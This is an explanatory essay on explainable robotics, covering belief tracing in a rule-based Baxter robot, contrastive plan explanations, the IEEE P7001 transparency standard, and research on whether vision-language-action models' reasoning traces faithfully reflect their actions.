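# Why robots should explain their decisions: accountability and better algorithms

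## What it means for a robot to explain a decision

Explainable robotics is the study of how a robot can give people the reasons for what it does. Early expert systems, which drew conclusions from hand-written rules, could already replay the chain of rules behind an answer. Johnson's 1994 programs for tactical air combat recorded their decisions during a mission and gave reasons on request. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) describes both efforts. The subject became pressing again once neural networks came to handle much of robot perception and control, because nobody can read the reason for an output from a network's weights.

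Explanations of a robot's planned actions usually serve either to debug the robot or to determine liability, according to a review by Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*. In *Integrated Commonsense Reasoning and Deep Learning for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, Mota, Sridharan and Leonardis (2020) argued that a robot that explains its decisions on demand would help its designers improve the algorithms and help establish accountability (roughly, who must answer for what the robot did). They added that such explanations are particularly hard to provide in an integrated robot system, one whose actions result from both explicit reasoning and learned models. Sridharan (2023) restated both points in *Integrated Knowledge-based Reasoning and Data-driven Learning for Explainable Agency in Robotics*.

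### One action on a tabletop

Their running example is a Baxter, a two-armed robot, at a table with some coloured blocks, a yellow ball and a toy pig. Someone gives it the goal of getting the yellow ball onto the orange block, but a blue block is already there.

Vision software first estimates from camera images which objects are present, their colours and shapes, and their relative positions. The software has learned from labelled images which arrangements count as "above" or "behind". Each estimate has a probability, and those above a threshold, such as 0.9, enter a logic program as plain statements, for example that the blue block is on the orange block. The program also contains axioms, which are rules about what an action changes, what prevents it, or what must be true in any state. One axiom is that the robot cannot pick up an object that is below another object.

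A solver uses the statements and axioms to compute an answer set, a consistent set of statements that the researchers treat as the robot's beliefs. "Belief" here means only a statement in that set. Given the goal, the same computation yields a plan: pick up the blue block, put it on the table, pick up the ball, put it on the orange block. Motion-planning software turns each step into movements of the arm. The cameras then record the new scene, and if the outcome differs from what the axioms predict, the robot may have to plan again.

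So no single component makes the gripper close on the blue block. If the vision software had located the blue block beside the orange one, the same rules would have produced a shorter plan, and the arm would have reached for the ball first.

When asked why it wants to pick up the blue block first, the robot answers that it has to put the ball on the orange block and that the blue block is on the orange block. It finds this answer by searching its axioms and beliefs. The answer explains the plan well but the perception much less fully, because the logical reasoning starts from the statement "the blue block is on the orange block", which comes from a learned model's numerical estimate. Estimates of 0.91 and 0.99 become the same statement, and the reasoning that follows does not use the difference.

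Some of the robot's axioms are also learned from labelled scenes, for example that an object on top of an irregular surface is unstable. A reason that sounds as if an engineer wrote it may therefore be a generalisation from a few dozen pictures. The usual tools for explaining neural networks cover only part of the decision. A heat map can mark the image regions that most influenced the recognition of the blue block, but it shows nothing about the ball or the goal. The combined system is difficult to explain because the action depends on both the neural network and the reasoning from axioms, and each has its own methods of explanation.

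Some newer robots replace both halves with one neural network that runs from sensor data almost to motor command, but others are still built from separate parts. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) argue in *HEXAR* that these modular robots remain essential, citing object navigation, where end-to-end systems can do well in simulation but modular ones do better in real buildings. Their test robot, a home assistant, has a task planner above separate skills for moving between rooms, speaking, asking people for help and recommending pizzas. The pizza recommender is a small decision tree trained on recipes. The Baxter is also still used as a teaching example in Sridharan's spring 2026 lectures at Edinburgh, *Cognition and Control in Integrated Robot Systems*.

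### Log, explanation, justification

Suppose the Baxter sets the blue block down too close to the edge of the table and it falls. A timestamped log of the camera images, the user's command, the arm's positions and the gripper's opening would show what happened. An explanation would add that the robot moved the block because the goal required the orange block to be clear, and put it on the table because it believed there was room.

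The draft of IEEE P7001, a transparency standard from the engineers' professional body, turns this difference into a scale. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the levels for accident investigators in *IEEE P7001*. One level requires a log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs. The next adds the robot's high-level decisions, and the one after that adds the reasons for them. Only the last of these levels records anything like an explanation. It is harder to meet than it looks because the logger needs access to internal processes that a robot's programming interface does not normally expose.

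An explanation may not always be better than a log, and P7001's drafters disagreed among themselves about this. A log is hard to read, but an explanation is an interpretation generated by the system, and it can introduce errors or bias that the raw record lacks. An investigator would presumably want both, to check one against the other.

A justification also addresses whether the action was right. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, gives the example of a driver who speeds and runs red lights to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, and later defends this by saying that the friend's life mattered more than the traffic rules. Langley reserves "justified agency" for systems that follow society's norms and explain their activities in those terms, whereas "explainable agency" requires only that a system can provide its reasons on request. The Baxter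 has reasons but no norms. If someone had asked that nobody touch the blue block, "it was on the orange block" would still correctly explain why the robot moved it, but would not justify moving it.

Researchers in the field do not always distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it. Mota and colleagues, for example, write of asking the robot to "justify" a step of its plan when they mean that it should give the reason for the step. The difference matters for accountability, because a complainant may need a truthful explanation of a bad decision.

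### Faithful and post hoc explanations

In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) compare explaining a decision to drawing a curve through a data point. Infinitely many curves fit the point, and many explanations fit the decision, but only one explanation matches the process that produced it. They call an explanation "introspective" if its content comes from that process, and a "post-hoc rationalisation" if it comes from another system that has only observed the behaviour from outside. An introspective explanation is more commonly called "faithful", meaning that it describes what produced the decision rather than merely sounding right.

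The name "post hoc" is slightly misleading, since the distinction also depends on the source of the explanation, not only its timing. The Baxter may answer a question long after it has moved the block, but it still uses the axioms and beliefs that generated the plan. A separate language model given only the log could also write a fluent and possibly correct explanation that the blue block was in the way. Sheh and Monteath warn that end users may be unable to tell the two kinds of explanation apart, and they consider it vital to know which kind one has when the purpose is correcting faults or accountability.

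A completely faithful explanation of a robot's decision is not really possible, and would not be much use. A printout of the computer's memory at every instruction would be perfectly accurate, but nobody could understand it. Sheh and Monteath say the same about printing all the weights of a neural network. Cynthia Rudin, a critic of post hoc methods, argues that an explanation completely faithful to a model's computation would simply be the model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes this objection and the charge that post hoc explanations are "fool's gold". Every usable explanation therefore leaves things out, and should be judged by whether it keeps what drove the decision.

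Researchers disagree about how strictly to define an explanation. Langley holds that only genuine insight into why the agent acted should count, and concludes that opaque policies trained on large datasets will not suffice. (A policy is the rule, often a neural network, that maps what a robot senses to what it does.) Sheh and Monteath are more permissive and hold that the standard should depend on how the explanation will be used. Langley's standard is safer for an inquiry, but applied literally it would reject the Baxter robot's vision system while accepting its planner. A more workable standard would require the robot to show which part of its answer is faithful to how it made the decision. For instance, it could add that the blue block's position was the vision system's estimate and state how probable that estimate was.

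### Who is asking

A developer asks for an explanation to find out what to change. If the block fell, the developer has to know whether an axiom was missing, the vision was wrong or the arm slipped, because each problem needs a different repair. It also helps to know where a learned component got its answer. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a military robot whose image recogniser mistakes a turtle for a weapon. It is useful to know which parts of the image mattered, but finding out what in the training data led to the error may show where else the robot will make it.

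Users ask broader questions and often have no idea what components the robot has. Love and colleagues say that people ask "Why did the robot not go to the kitchen" but mostly don't ask "Why did pose estimation fail?" Winfield and colleagues add questions about the future, such as someone asking a care robot what it would do if they fell. Sheh and Monteath even say that, for a user with a service robot, a plausible and acceptable answer may be better than the true one. That seems fine for a robot that took the long way round the building, but awkward if the robot later hurts somebody, since what it told the user may then be part of the evidence.

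An accident investigator needs the sequence of events and, ideally, the robot's internal decisions before the accident. A court depends heavily on the investigator's findings, which lawyers and expert witnesses have to interpret. They may also want evidence about the company that the Baxter's answers about blocks can't provide, such as whether it had certified quality management or had assessed the product's ethical risks.

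The P7001 draft also provides for bystanders and safety certifiers. It has no separate group for developers, because they must apply the standard, so the first beneficiary in Sridharan's argument is missing from the main list of those to whom a robot must be transparent. The groups can also overlap. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews by Hoffman and colleagues in which supposedly distinct stakeholders were not always distinguishable. An engineer at the manufacturer who investigates an accident may be both repairing the product and preparing the company's defence.

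### Explainable agency

Langley and colleagues wrote their 2017 paper to specify what a robot must be able to do before it can serve such people. They listed four abilities under the name "explainable agency":

1. It can explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected of each, and why it preferred the one it chose.
2. It can report what it did at different levels of detail, and relate those actions to its goals and plans.
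3. It can explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and discuss what it would have done in other circumstances.
4. It can put all this in terms that people already use, such as beliefs, goals and activities.

The Baxter would need the third ability when the blue block fell. It should be able to report that it expected the block to stay on the table, that the cameras then showed the block had fallen, and what new plan it made in response.

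These abilities require the robot to represent its choices in a form that can support an explanation, remember the options it considered and the anomalies it met, and retrieve the relevant part when someone asks a question. If the planner discards its rejected options, the robot can only answer later questions about them with a reconstruction. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) concludes that engineers should therefore design explainability in from the start rather than hope to add it during development.

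Langley and colleagues knew of no system in 2017 that met all four criteria. They recognized that a robot could meet them all and still explain itself badly, so they proposed testing whether people could predict the robot's behaviour better after talking to it. This is a sensible test of a user's understanding, but it would not show whether the explanations helped a developer fix a bug faster.

### Helpful or necessary

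Mota and colleagues wrote in 2020 that explainability "will help establish accountability in the robot's decision making" and help the designer improve the algorithms, though "it remains an open problem". In 2023 Sridharan made the slightly weaker claim that explanations "can help improve the algorithms and establish accountability". Neither sentence implies that explanations are necessary for either goal. A footnote in the 2020 paper cites a debate on whether machine learning needs interpretability at all.

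The experiments test whether the robot learns correct axioms, plans well with them, and retrieves the right beliefs when someone asks a question. Both benefits depend on these abilities, but the experiments don't measure either benefit. Nobody had to repair the Baxter with its explanations and then without them, or hold anyone responsible for a fallen block.

Even the modest claim that explanations help needs its own evidence, because an explanation can do harm. The 2025 defence of post hoc methods in medicine reports a finding that such explanations did not reduce people's over-reliance on automated advice, and in some cases increased it. Medical software differs from a robot with a planner, and an explanation taken from the Baxter's own rules is of a better kind than the ones in that literature, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that explanations help.

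Langley and colleagues go further, saying that autonomous agents must be able to explain their decisions before people will trust them. *Back to the Future of Integrated Robot Systems* (Sridharan, 2025) lists transparent decision-making among the key requirements for robots in the physical world. Winfield and colleagues make the strongest claim, that "without adequate transparency, accountability is impossible".

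Evidence that explanations help would not show that they are necessary. Suppose developers who can question a robot find its faults in half the time that others take. The others still find the faults, perhaps with logs, a simulator and patience. Showing that explanations are necessary would require ruling out those other methods and, for accountability, the possibility that a court simply holds the manufacturer responsible whatever the robot's reasons were. The claim by Winfield and colleagues is also broader than it first appears, since "transparency" in P7001 includes user manuals and data recorders, so a robot could have a good deal of transparency without being able to answer any questions.

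Winfield and colleagues describe such a robot in a worked example, in which a fictional company specifies a vacuum cleaner for hospitals. The specification requires a log of the machine's high-level decisions, but not of its reasons, and does not require a function that answers "why" questions. Winfield and colleagues justify leaving out the reasons on the grounds that the cleaner has only a limited number of behaviours and does not learn. The Baxter, by contrast, learns and makes a new plan for every arrangement of the table.

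## How a robot that reasons with rules answers a why-question

Because its plans vary with the table, the Baxter has to construct each answer when someone asks. A fairly short program can do this, because every axiom has one of three standard forms. The program finds the relevant axioms by matching their parts against the question.

### Axioms and defaults

A *causal law* gives the effect of an action. For example, if the robot puts a block down on a cup, the block is then on the cup. A *state constraint* connects facts that hold at the same moment. An object in the robot's hand, for instance, is wherever the robot is. An *executability condition* rules out an action in certain circumstances. The rule about objects below other objects is one, and another rules out giving a cup to a person in a different room.

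The designer writes these axioms in a formal language, and software translates them into the logic program, adding a time step to each fact and action. In slightly simplified notation, the condition about picking things up becomes:

`¬occurs(pickup(robot, A), I) ← holds(below(A, B), I)`

The arrow means "if" and ¬ means "not", so the rule means that the robot does not pick up object A at step I if A is below object B at that step. Logicians call the part before the arrow the head and the part after it the body. A and B stand for any objects, and the program replaces them with the actual objects on the table. The program also contains inertia axioms, under which a fact stays true until something changes it. Without these axioms, the robot would have no belief about the orange block after moving the pig.

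Some of the robot's knowledge consists of rules of thumb, called defaults. Sridharan's example is that books are usually in the study, except cookbooks, which are in the kitchen. Reasoning with defaults requires a logic in which new information can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary deductive logic. The robot may conclude that a book is in the study, then see it in the office and withdraw the conclusion. When an observation would otherwise contradict a default, "consistency-restoring" rules let the robot treat the case as an exception. The logic also distinguishes believing that a statement is false from merely not believing that it is true, so a statement can be true, false or unknown.

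Defaults make the robot's answers sound more certain than its knowledge is. In one trial, someone asked the Baxter why it had not put the orange cube on the blue cube, and it answered that the blue cube was small. That answer depends on a default the robot had learned, that a large object on a small one is typically unstable, but the robot did not tell the user that this is only typically true.

### Reading the plan off the answer set

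For each time step, the answer set contains statements about which facts hold and which actions occur. Suppose the blue block is on the orange block and the goal is to have the orange block on the table. The actions in the answer set are then the plan:

`occurs(pickup(robot, blue), 0)`
`occurs(putdown(robot, blue, table), 1)`
`occurs(pickup(robot, orange), 2)`
`occurs(putdown(robot, orange, table), 3)`

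If someone asks the robot to describe its plan, it collects these statements in order and turns each one into a sentence. This is the simplest of the four kinds of request it can answer. It can also explain why it did something, why it did not do something else, and why it believes something. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) had listed the two questions about actions among the things a planning system should be able to explain, and Sridharan's group added the question about beliefs.

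Software transcribes a spoken question, labels the parts of speech and looks up synonyms so the robot can match the question to its limited vocabulary. The robot then inserts the statements it has found in the answer set into fixed sentence templates. The answers sound stilted, but unlike a language model, a template cannot add a plausible reason that isn't in the answer set.

### Why the blue block came first

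Now suppose the robot has carried out the plan, and someone asks why it picked up the blue block at step 0. It derives the answer as follows:

1. It retrieves the actions that came after step 0, which include picking up the orange block at step 2.
2. It looks for executability conditions that could have prevented those actions. For picking up the orange block, it finds the condition above, about objects below other objects. With the actual blocks in place of A and B, the body becomes "the orange block is below the blue block".
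3. It checks that statement in two successive states. At step 0 the statement is in the answer set. At step 1, when the blue block is in the robot's hand, it is not.
4. It pairs the obstacle that disappeared with the later action, and puts both into a template.

The robot answers that it had to pick up the orange block, which was below the blue block. In this method, the reason for an action is that it removed an obstacle to a later action. The robot has to compare the states before and after the action because an obstacle that is still there afterwards cannot explain it.

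The same procedure would explain why the robot then put the blue block down. Another axiom prevents it from picking up an object while holding a different one. The robot is holding the blue block at step 1 but not at step 2, and it still has to pick up the orange block.

Applied literally, though, the procedure also gives a silly reason for the first action, which is that the robot had to put the blue block on the table and could not do so without first holding it. This is true, but the published answer sensibly leaves it out. Fox and colleagues warn that explanations can easily end up stating the obvious, and give "because it got me closer to the goal" as an example of a reply that explains nothing. The last action of a plan has the opposite problem. It makes no later action possible, so the only reason left to give is the goal.

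Searching all the later actions, not only the next one, is useful when cause and effect are far apart. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. It did this because demand would be so high at the evening peak that the network could no longer change its configuration. Someone who looked only at the next step would probably have thought the reversal pointless.

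### Tracing a belief to its source

To explain why it did not take an action, the robot looks for executability conditions with that action in the head and checks whether their bodies are true in the answer set. Suppose someone asks why it did not put the blue block on the tennis ball. One condition rules out putting an object on anything with an irregular surface, and the answer set contains the statement that the tennis ball has one. The robot answers that the ball's surface is irregular.

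Often the reason has a further reason behind it. Belief tracing follows the whole chain:

1. Take the belief or the rejected action, and find every axiom that has it in the head.
2. Put the actual objects into the body of each axiom, and check whether the answer set supports the result.
3. Add a branch to a tree for each axiom that passes, recording the axiom and the supporting statements.
4. Treat those supporting statements as new beliefs to explain, and repeat until no further axiom applies.

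Each path from the starting belief to the end of a branch is a candidate explanation. For instance, the robot may believe that an object is unstable. Under one axiom, an object is unstable if it has a small base. Under another, an object has a small base if it is big and has a small object below it. When asked why the object is unstable, the robot answers that the object is big and has a small object below it.

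That spoken answer gives the facts at the end of the chain but leaves out both rules. This probably suits a user. But a developer may well suspect that the rule about small bases is wrong, and would need to see the rule itself, which is in the tree.

The chain can only be as complete as the robot's knowledge. *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota and Sridharan, 2020) describes a robot that has put a white block on a green can. Asked why it did not pick up the can at step 5, the robot answers that the white block was on top. Asked why it believes that, it should answer that it put the block there at step 4. It can give this second answer only after it has learned the causal law that putting one object on another causes the first to be on the second. Until then, it has a correct belief and a record of the action but can't connect them.

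Many chains end in an observation. When someone asked the Baxter why it believed that the red cube had been below the blue cube at the start, it replied that it had observed this at step 0. Belief tracing stops there, so a mistaken observation would produce the same reply as a correct one.

Several branches may support the same belief. An object might be unstable because it is too big for the object below it and also because that object has an irregular surface. An earlier version of the software picked a branch at random, and the 2023 version picks one of the shortest. Both methods give the user a valid reason, but random choice could give different answers to the same question, and a branch's length is a poor guide to its importance. An accident investigator would want the whole tree, and a developer who acted on a single branch might correct one cause of the instability and leave the other.

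The robot can also answer some questions about things that never happened. When someone asked what would happen if the ball were rolled, it reasoned forward from its axioms and replied that the structure of blocks would be unstable.

### How much to say, and asking back

A correct answer can still be far too long or too vague. Sridharan builds on a 2019 theory of explanations, written with Ben Meadows, that describes an answer by its position on three axes.

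Abstraction is the level of detail at which the robot describes the world. The robot first plans using rooms and whole objects, then works out each step using grid cells and parts of objects. A plan to fetch a cup has four steps at the coarse level: go to the kitchen, pick up the cup, go back to the study, and put the cup down. When asked for a detailed account, the robot reported that it had moved to a particular cell in the kitchen and picked up the large cup by its handle.

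Specificity is how many considerations the robot includes in its explanation. It might say that it took the longer corridor because the shorter one was crowded, or also mention its energy level and whether it could move safely. Verbosity is how fully it reports. A description of a plan could give only the last action and how it achieves the goal, every action, or every action with its preconditions and effects.

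The robot adjusts its answer to words in the request, such as "briefly" or "more detailed", and otherwise uses its previous or default settings. This seems sensible for everyday use, but it is less satisfactory when somebody later relies on the answer as evidence, because a brief answer can be true and still omit the consideration that mattered. For example, someone who heard only that the short corridor was crowded would not learn that the battery was low.

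Sometimes the robot cannot tell which object or which moment a person means. It then asks a clarifying question, and chooses the wording by three rules of thumb. It prefers attributes that fit as few of the candidate objects as possible, it uses as few attributes as it can, and it favours attributes that it can easily detect and that people like to use, if it has that information. In one simulated scene, a person told the robot to move "the yellow object" onto the green cube. Of the three yellow objects, a cube was already on the green cube and a cylinder was underneath other things, so the robot asked whether it should move the yellow duck. The person meant the cylinder, which the robot found out before moving anything.

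### Testing the answers

Sridharan tested the four kinds of answer on 40 arrangements of five to seven real objects and 40 simulated arrangements of seven to nine. Each arrangement had five goals, and each goal led to four questions, so the real and simulated sets each had 200 plans and 800 questions. The researchers asked the robot to describe its plan and to justify an action chosen at random. They then changed one detail of that action at random and asked why the robot had not done that instead. Finally, they asked about a related belief.

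The robot answered once with some axioms missing from its knowledge, and once after learning them by comparing expected and observed outcomes. Precision is the share of the statements in its answer that belonged there. Recall is the share of the statements it should have included that it did include. The table gives each score without the learned axioms and then with them.

| Request | Precision, real | Recall, real | Precision, simulated | Recall, simulated |
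|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the plan | 78.5% → 100% | 67.5% → 100% | 70.8% → 100% | 58% → 100% |
| Why X? | 76.3% → 95.3% | 66.8% → 95.3% | 65.6% → 93.0% | 57% → 93.0% |
| Why not X? | 96.6% → 96.6% | 64% → 100% | 90.5% → 96.4% | 65.2% → 100% |
| Why believe Y? | 96.7% → 99% | 95.6% → 100% | 92.7% → 98.4% | 90.3% → 99.2% |

The "why not" row for real scenes shows that, before the robot learned the missing axioms, nearly everything in its answers was right, but they left out about a third of what they should have contained. This is expected, because a robot that has no axiom against picking up an object from under another cannot mention the object on top. The listener gets no sign that anything is missing.

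Learning the axioms may slightly reduce precision. In a version of the study with half as many plans and questions, Mota and Sridharan found that recall for "why not" questions in real scenes rose from 68.89% to 100%, while precision fell from 100% to 95.92%. Most of the remaining errors in both studies were harmless, with the robot adding an irrelevant statement to an otherwise correct answer.

Precision in describing a plan was as low as 78.5%, which is surprising because the robot only has to read out its own actions. The likely reason is that about half of its plans for real scenes were wrong without the learned axioms, and an accurate description of a wrong plan would not match the answer the designer expected. If so, the test measures agreement with the designer more than faithfulness, and a robot would lose marks for truthfully reporting a mistaken belief.

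The designer also supplied the correct answers by hand in the 2023 test. In the 2020 study, the researchers produced them by combining manual input with automatic selection of the relevant statements, which makes the comparison somewhat less independent. No outsider judged the answers in either study, and Sridharan leaves studies with human participants to future work. The near-perfect scores therefore show that belief tracing retrieves what its designers think it should in scenes with fewer than ten objects.

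### Forcing the alternative and comparing plans

Executability conditions explain why the robot could not do something, but not why it chose one possible plan over another. Nothing prevented the Baxter from picking up the toy pig, so when someone asked why it had not, it had to answer that the pig was not related to the goal. In the scene with the yellow cylinder, the robot moved a green mug first but could equally well have started with the yellow cube. It could explain why the mug had to move at some point, but no axiom required it to move the mug first.

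In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions. About 90% were contrastive, meaning that people asked why the plan contained one thing rather than another, even if they did not mention the alternative. In the most common type, with 75 questions, people asked why the plan included a certain action at all.

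A planner can answer a why-question by trying the alternative. Fox and colleagues proposed running the plan up to the disputed point, inserting the action the person would have preferred, and planning again from there. If the new plan is worse, or if there isn't one, that justifies the original. But the planner may undo the inserted action and return to its old plan. Forbidding it to revisit the earlier state helps a little, but it can still return to the old plan a few steps later, and then the comparison shows only how much worse a detour makes that plan.

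In *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018) worked through several versions of the idea on a delivery problem. Two packages have to go to different places, and the planner uses two trucks, finishing at time 62. The user wants to keep one truck in reserve, so asks for both packages to go in the same truck.

When the planner started over with the user's loading action as an added requirement, it swapped the packages between the trucks and still used both, which satisfied the request as worded but not its purpose. Requiring the action within a certain time window gave the same result. Planning from the moment just after the user's action produced a one-truck plan that finished at time 104. But in a variant where one driver started far away, this method kept that driver's long walk in the plan, although the other driver could have done the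 job, and the plan finished at 186. Planning the parts before and after the user's action separately removed the walk and brought the finish time back to 104. Even this method can lose the context of the request, for instance if the user changes the first loading action instead of the second. Borgo and colleagues left open how to work out which parts of the context matter.

Krarup and colleagues turned the approach into a general procedure. They write Π for the original planning problem and φ for the constraint that a question implies. Any plan for the restricted problem, Π × φ, must also be a valid plan for Π that satisfies φ. To force an action into the plan, their software adds a marker that becomes true when the action happens, and makes that marker part of the goal. The same planner then solves the restricted problem, and a separate program checks the result against the original model.

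In one example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets. In the original plan Jerry moves both, which takes 20.003 time units. A user might ask why Tom does not load the second pallet, since he passes its shelf. With that action forced into the plan, the total rises to 23.502, so the user can see that the suggestion works but takes about 3.5 units longer. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) defines the comparison between plans as the actions that stayed the same, those removed, those added, and the difference in cost, which here is time.

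A planner can also follow a suggestion without doing anything useful. When the user asked why Tom did not set up shelf 4, the new plan had Tom set it up and then leave it unused, at a cost of 23.004. Krarup and colleagues then required the action to contribute to a goal. The planner had Tom put a pallet on shelf 4 and pick it up again, which raised the cost to 29.003. It's hard to see what a user would learn from that, except perhaps that shelf 4 isn't useful for the job.

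Replanning takes time, and sometimes it fails. In tests with 840 automatically generated questions, the median delay was under four seconds for each problem, but in 86 cases the planner found no solution within the time limit (three minutes for most problems). Thirty of these cases came from the 120 questions that removed an action from the plan, more than from any other type, and people in the first study asked this type most often.

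When the planner finds no alternative plan, the action may be indispensable, or the planner may only have run out of time. If someone applied this method to the Baxter and forbade it to pick up the blue block, the robot would have no way to reach the orange block, and the planner would return nothing. The executability condition gives the actual reason in one sentence. Tracing axioms therefore works best when the alternative is impossible, and comparing plans works best when it is possible but worse.

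Sometimes the alternative plan is better. For one hard problem in the tests, a randomly generated question led the planner to a plan about 85 units shorter than its original of 256. Planners for complex problems often return a good plan rather than the best one, and an extra constraint can happen to lead the search to a better one. The answer to "why not do it my way?" is then that the planner had not found that way. In this case the comparison improves the plan, which is a small example of how roboticists hope explanations will help developers. But it cannot reveal a mistake in the model, because the planner uses the same model for both plans.

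Unlike Sridharan, Krarup and colleagues tested their explanations on people. Twenty volunteers questioned the warehouse plan until they were satisfied or no longer found the tool useful. Half saw the differences between the plans in colour, with the costs highlighted, and half saw the two plans side by side without this help. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without, a statistically significant difference. Since both groups received alternative plans, the experiment tested the display more than the contrastive method. It also measured satisfaction, not whether people had understood the plan correctly. Several participants wanted more than a comparison. One asked for "the logic behind the reason" for an action, which is closer to what belief tracing provides.

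## Whether a learned robot model's stated reasons are its real ones

Belief tracing needs axioms, which a vision-language-action model doesn't have. Such a model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually build these models on top of language models, so they can also train them to write a few sentences before each movement. This text, called a reasoning trace, can read much like the Baxter's answers, but it is another output of the network, whereas the Baxter composes its answers from the rules that produced its plan. Only experiments can show whether the trace has much to do with the movement.

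### Writing before moving

*Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement. Before each movement, the model restates the task, writes a plan, picks the current sub-task, gives a movement command in words and lists the objects it can see. It then outputs the few numbers that move the arm. It generates the text and numbers one small piece at a time, and each piece can depend on everything before it, so the model can use the text when it computes the movement.

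That order makes it natural to assume that the text governs the movement. But if o is what the robot observes, z the trace and a the action, the model works like this:

`π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)`

The last term contains the camera image o as well as the text z, so the network can compute the movement from the image alone. Ordinary training does little to discourage this. Developers adjust the weights until the model reproduces both the example text and the recorded movement, and a model could do both well by learning them as separate tasks.

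The example text is also a questionable source of reasons. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) generated this text for their driving model by giving Google's Gemini a camera image from a recorded drive, the path the car took over the next six seconds, and a chart of its speed. They instructed Gemini to justify the manoeuvre without mentioning the path or the chart. The driving model therefore learned from post hoc explanations by a system that had been shown what the car did but had to write as if it hadn't. This teaches a model to produce plausible reasons for a manoeuvre rather than to report its own processing.

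NVIDIA's developers tried to improve such data for their own driving model. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), some earlier traces only described the scene, and others cited events that had not yet happened when the car had to decide. The developers tied each new trace to one driving decision and included only the factors that motivated it. This should give better examples, but the network can still use the image directly.

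### Useful reasons and faithful reasons

Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance. There is fairly good evidence that some reasoning traces are functional without being faithful.

An annotator compared the reasoning traces that two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo model wrote for 200 driving scenes, one from before reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and one from after. The later version often predicted a better path even when its reasoning was the same or worse. Foutter and colleagues call the link between the reasoning and the predicted path inconclusive.

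In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a robot-arm model to output its movement before its explanation, reversing the usual order. In simulated household tasks, the model succeeded 62.0% of the time without any reasoning text, 67.1% when it wrote the text first, and 69.2% when it wrote the text last. Text written last could not have influenced the movement that preceded it. Lin and colleagues conclude that learning to write reasons improves the network's internal representations, and that the model can benefit without using those reasons as input. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) similarly concludes that reasoning helps by shaping those representations, not simply by being longer or more explicit.

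So a higher success rate is not evidence that the trace is true. As with the Baxter, an explanation given after the movement could still be faithful, but this training does not require it to be.

### The chain from camera to trajectory

To say what faithfulness would require, Foutter and colleagues divide the decision into stages. The observation o includes the camera image and the car's own motion. From it the model writes a scene description z₁, a justification z₂ and a chosen manoeuvre z₃, such as "yield" combined with "lane keeping". It then outputs a trajectory a, made of 24 points over six seconds. In a perfectly faithful model, each stage would depend only on the one before it:

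`o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a`

`π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃)`

The observation now appears only in the first term, so anything in the image that affects the trajectory has to pass through the text.

This definition comes with a test. A researcher overwrites one stage, lets the model regenerate the later ones, and checks whether the trajectory follows. If the researcher changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car must plan a right turn, even though the original image led it to go straight on:

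`p(a | do(z₃ = turn right), o) = p(a | z₃ = turn right)`

Here, "do" means the researcher set the value by hand. Foutter and colleagues call a model that passes such tests at every stage "mechanistically faithful".

Taken literally, this standard is too strict for a real car. The words "turn right" don't give the position of the kerb, so a model that computed its trajectory from those words alone would be dangerous. A more sensible requirement would be that the text determines which manoeuvre the car makes, with the details worked out from the camera images.

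Foutter and colleagues consider the overwriting test impractical as a direct training target. They use a weaker test that needs only finished traces and consists of five yes-or-no checks:

1. The image supports the scene description.
2. The scene description supports the justification.
3. The justification supports the chosen manoeuvre.
4. The trajectory carries out the manoeuvre.
5. The trajectory carries out what the justification describes.

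Each check R counts as 1 if the pair is consistent and 0 if not, and the score is their product:

`F = R(o, z₁) × R(z₁, z₂) × R(z₂, z₃) × R(z₃, a) × R(z₂, a)`

Failing any one check makes the whole score zero. The fifth check is included because a trajectory might fit a broad label like "yield" and still contradict the justification.

A mechanistically faithful model would pass all five checks, given a judge who makes no mistakes, because each stage would follow from the one before. A failed check therefore counts against faithfulness. (The proof also assumes that a stage which causes the next one fits it in meaning. A badly trained model could react to its own words in the wrong way, for instance by speeding up whenever it wrote "pedestrian".)

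Passing the checks proves much less. Suppose one part of a network detects a red light and produces text saying the car should stop, while another part detects the same light and applies the brakes. The text matches the movement and gives the right cause, but the car would still brake without it. A developer who relied on the text could still go wrong, because correcting the part that produces it would not change the braking.

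### Scores on German roads

Foutter and colleagues trained their model on American driving and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. After supervised training on the example traces, they tried several kinds of reinforcement learning. One rewarded only accurate trajectories. Another also used an AI judge to compare the model's reasons with the reference reasons. Their own method added a critic called Pinocchio, a smaller model they had trained to predict whether each of the five pairs is consistent.

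| Training after the supervised stage | All five checks passed | Trajectory fits manoeuvre | Trajectory fits justification | Average trajectory error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 60.1% | 43.2% | 6.12 m |
| Trajectory accuracy only | 43.4% | 73.6% | 59.1% | 4.17 m |
| With AI judge of reasons | 57.5% | 78.3% | 64.8% | 4.28 m |
| With Pinocchio critic | 61.4% | 82.5% | 71.1% | 4.32 m |

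The critic more than doubled the share of fully consistent traces compared with supervised training alone, but the average error was nearly 4% higher than after training only on trajectory accuracy. In every version, the manoeuvre the model chose in its text fitted the written justification at least 95% of the time, but the movement matched the text much less often.

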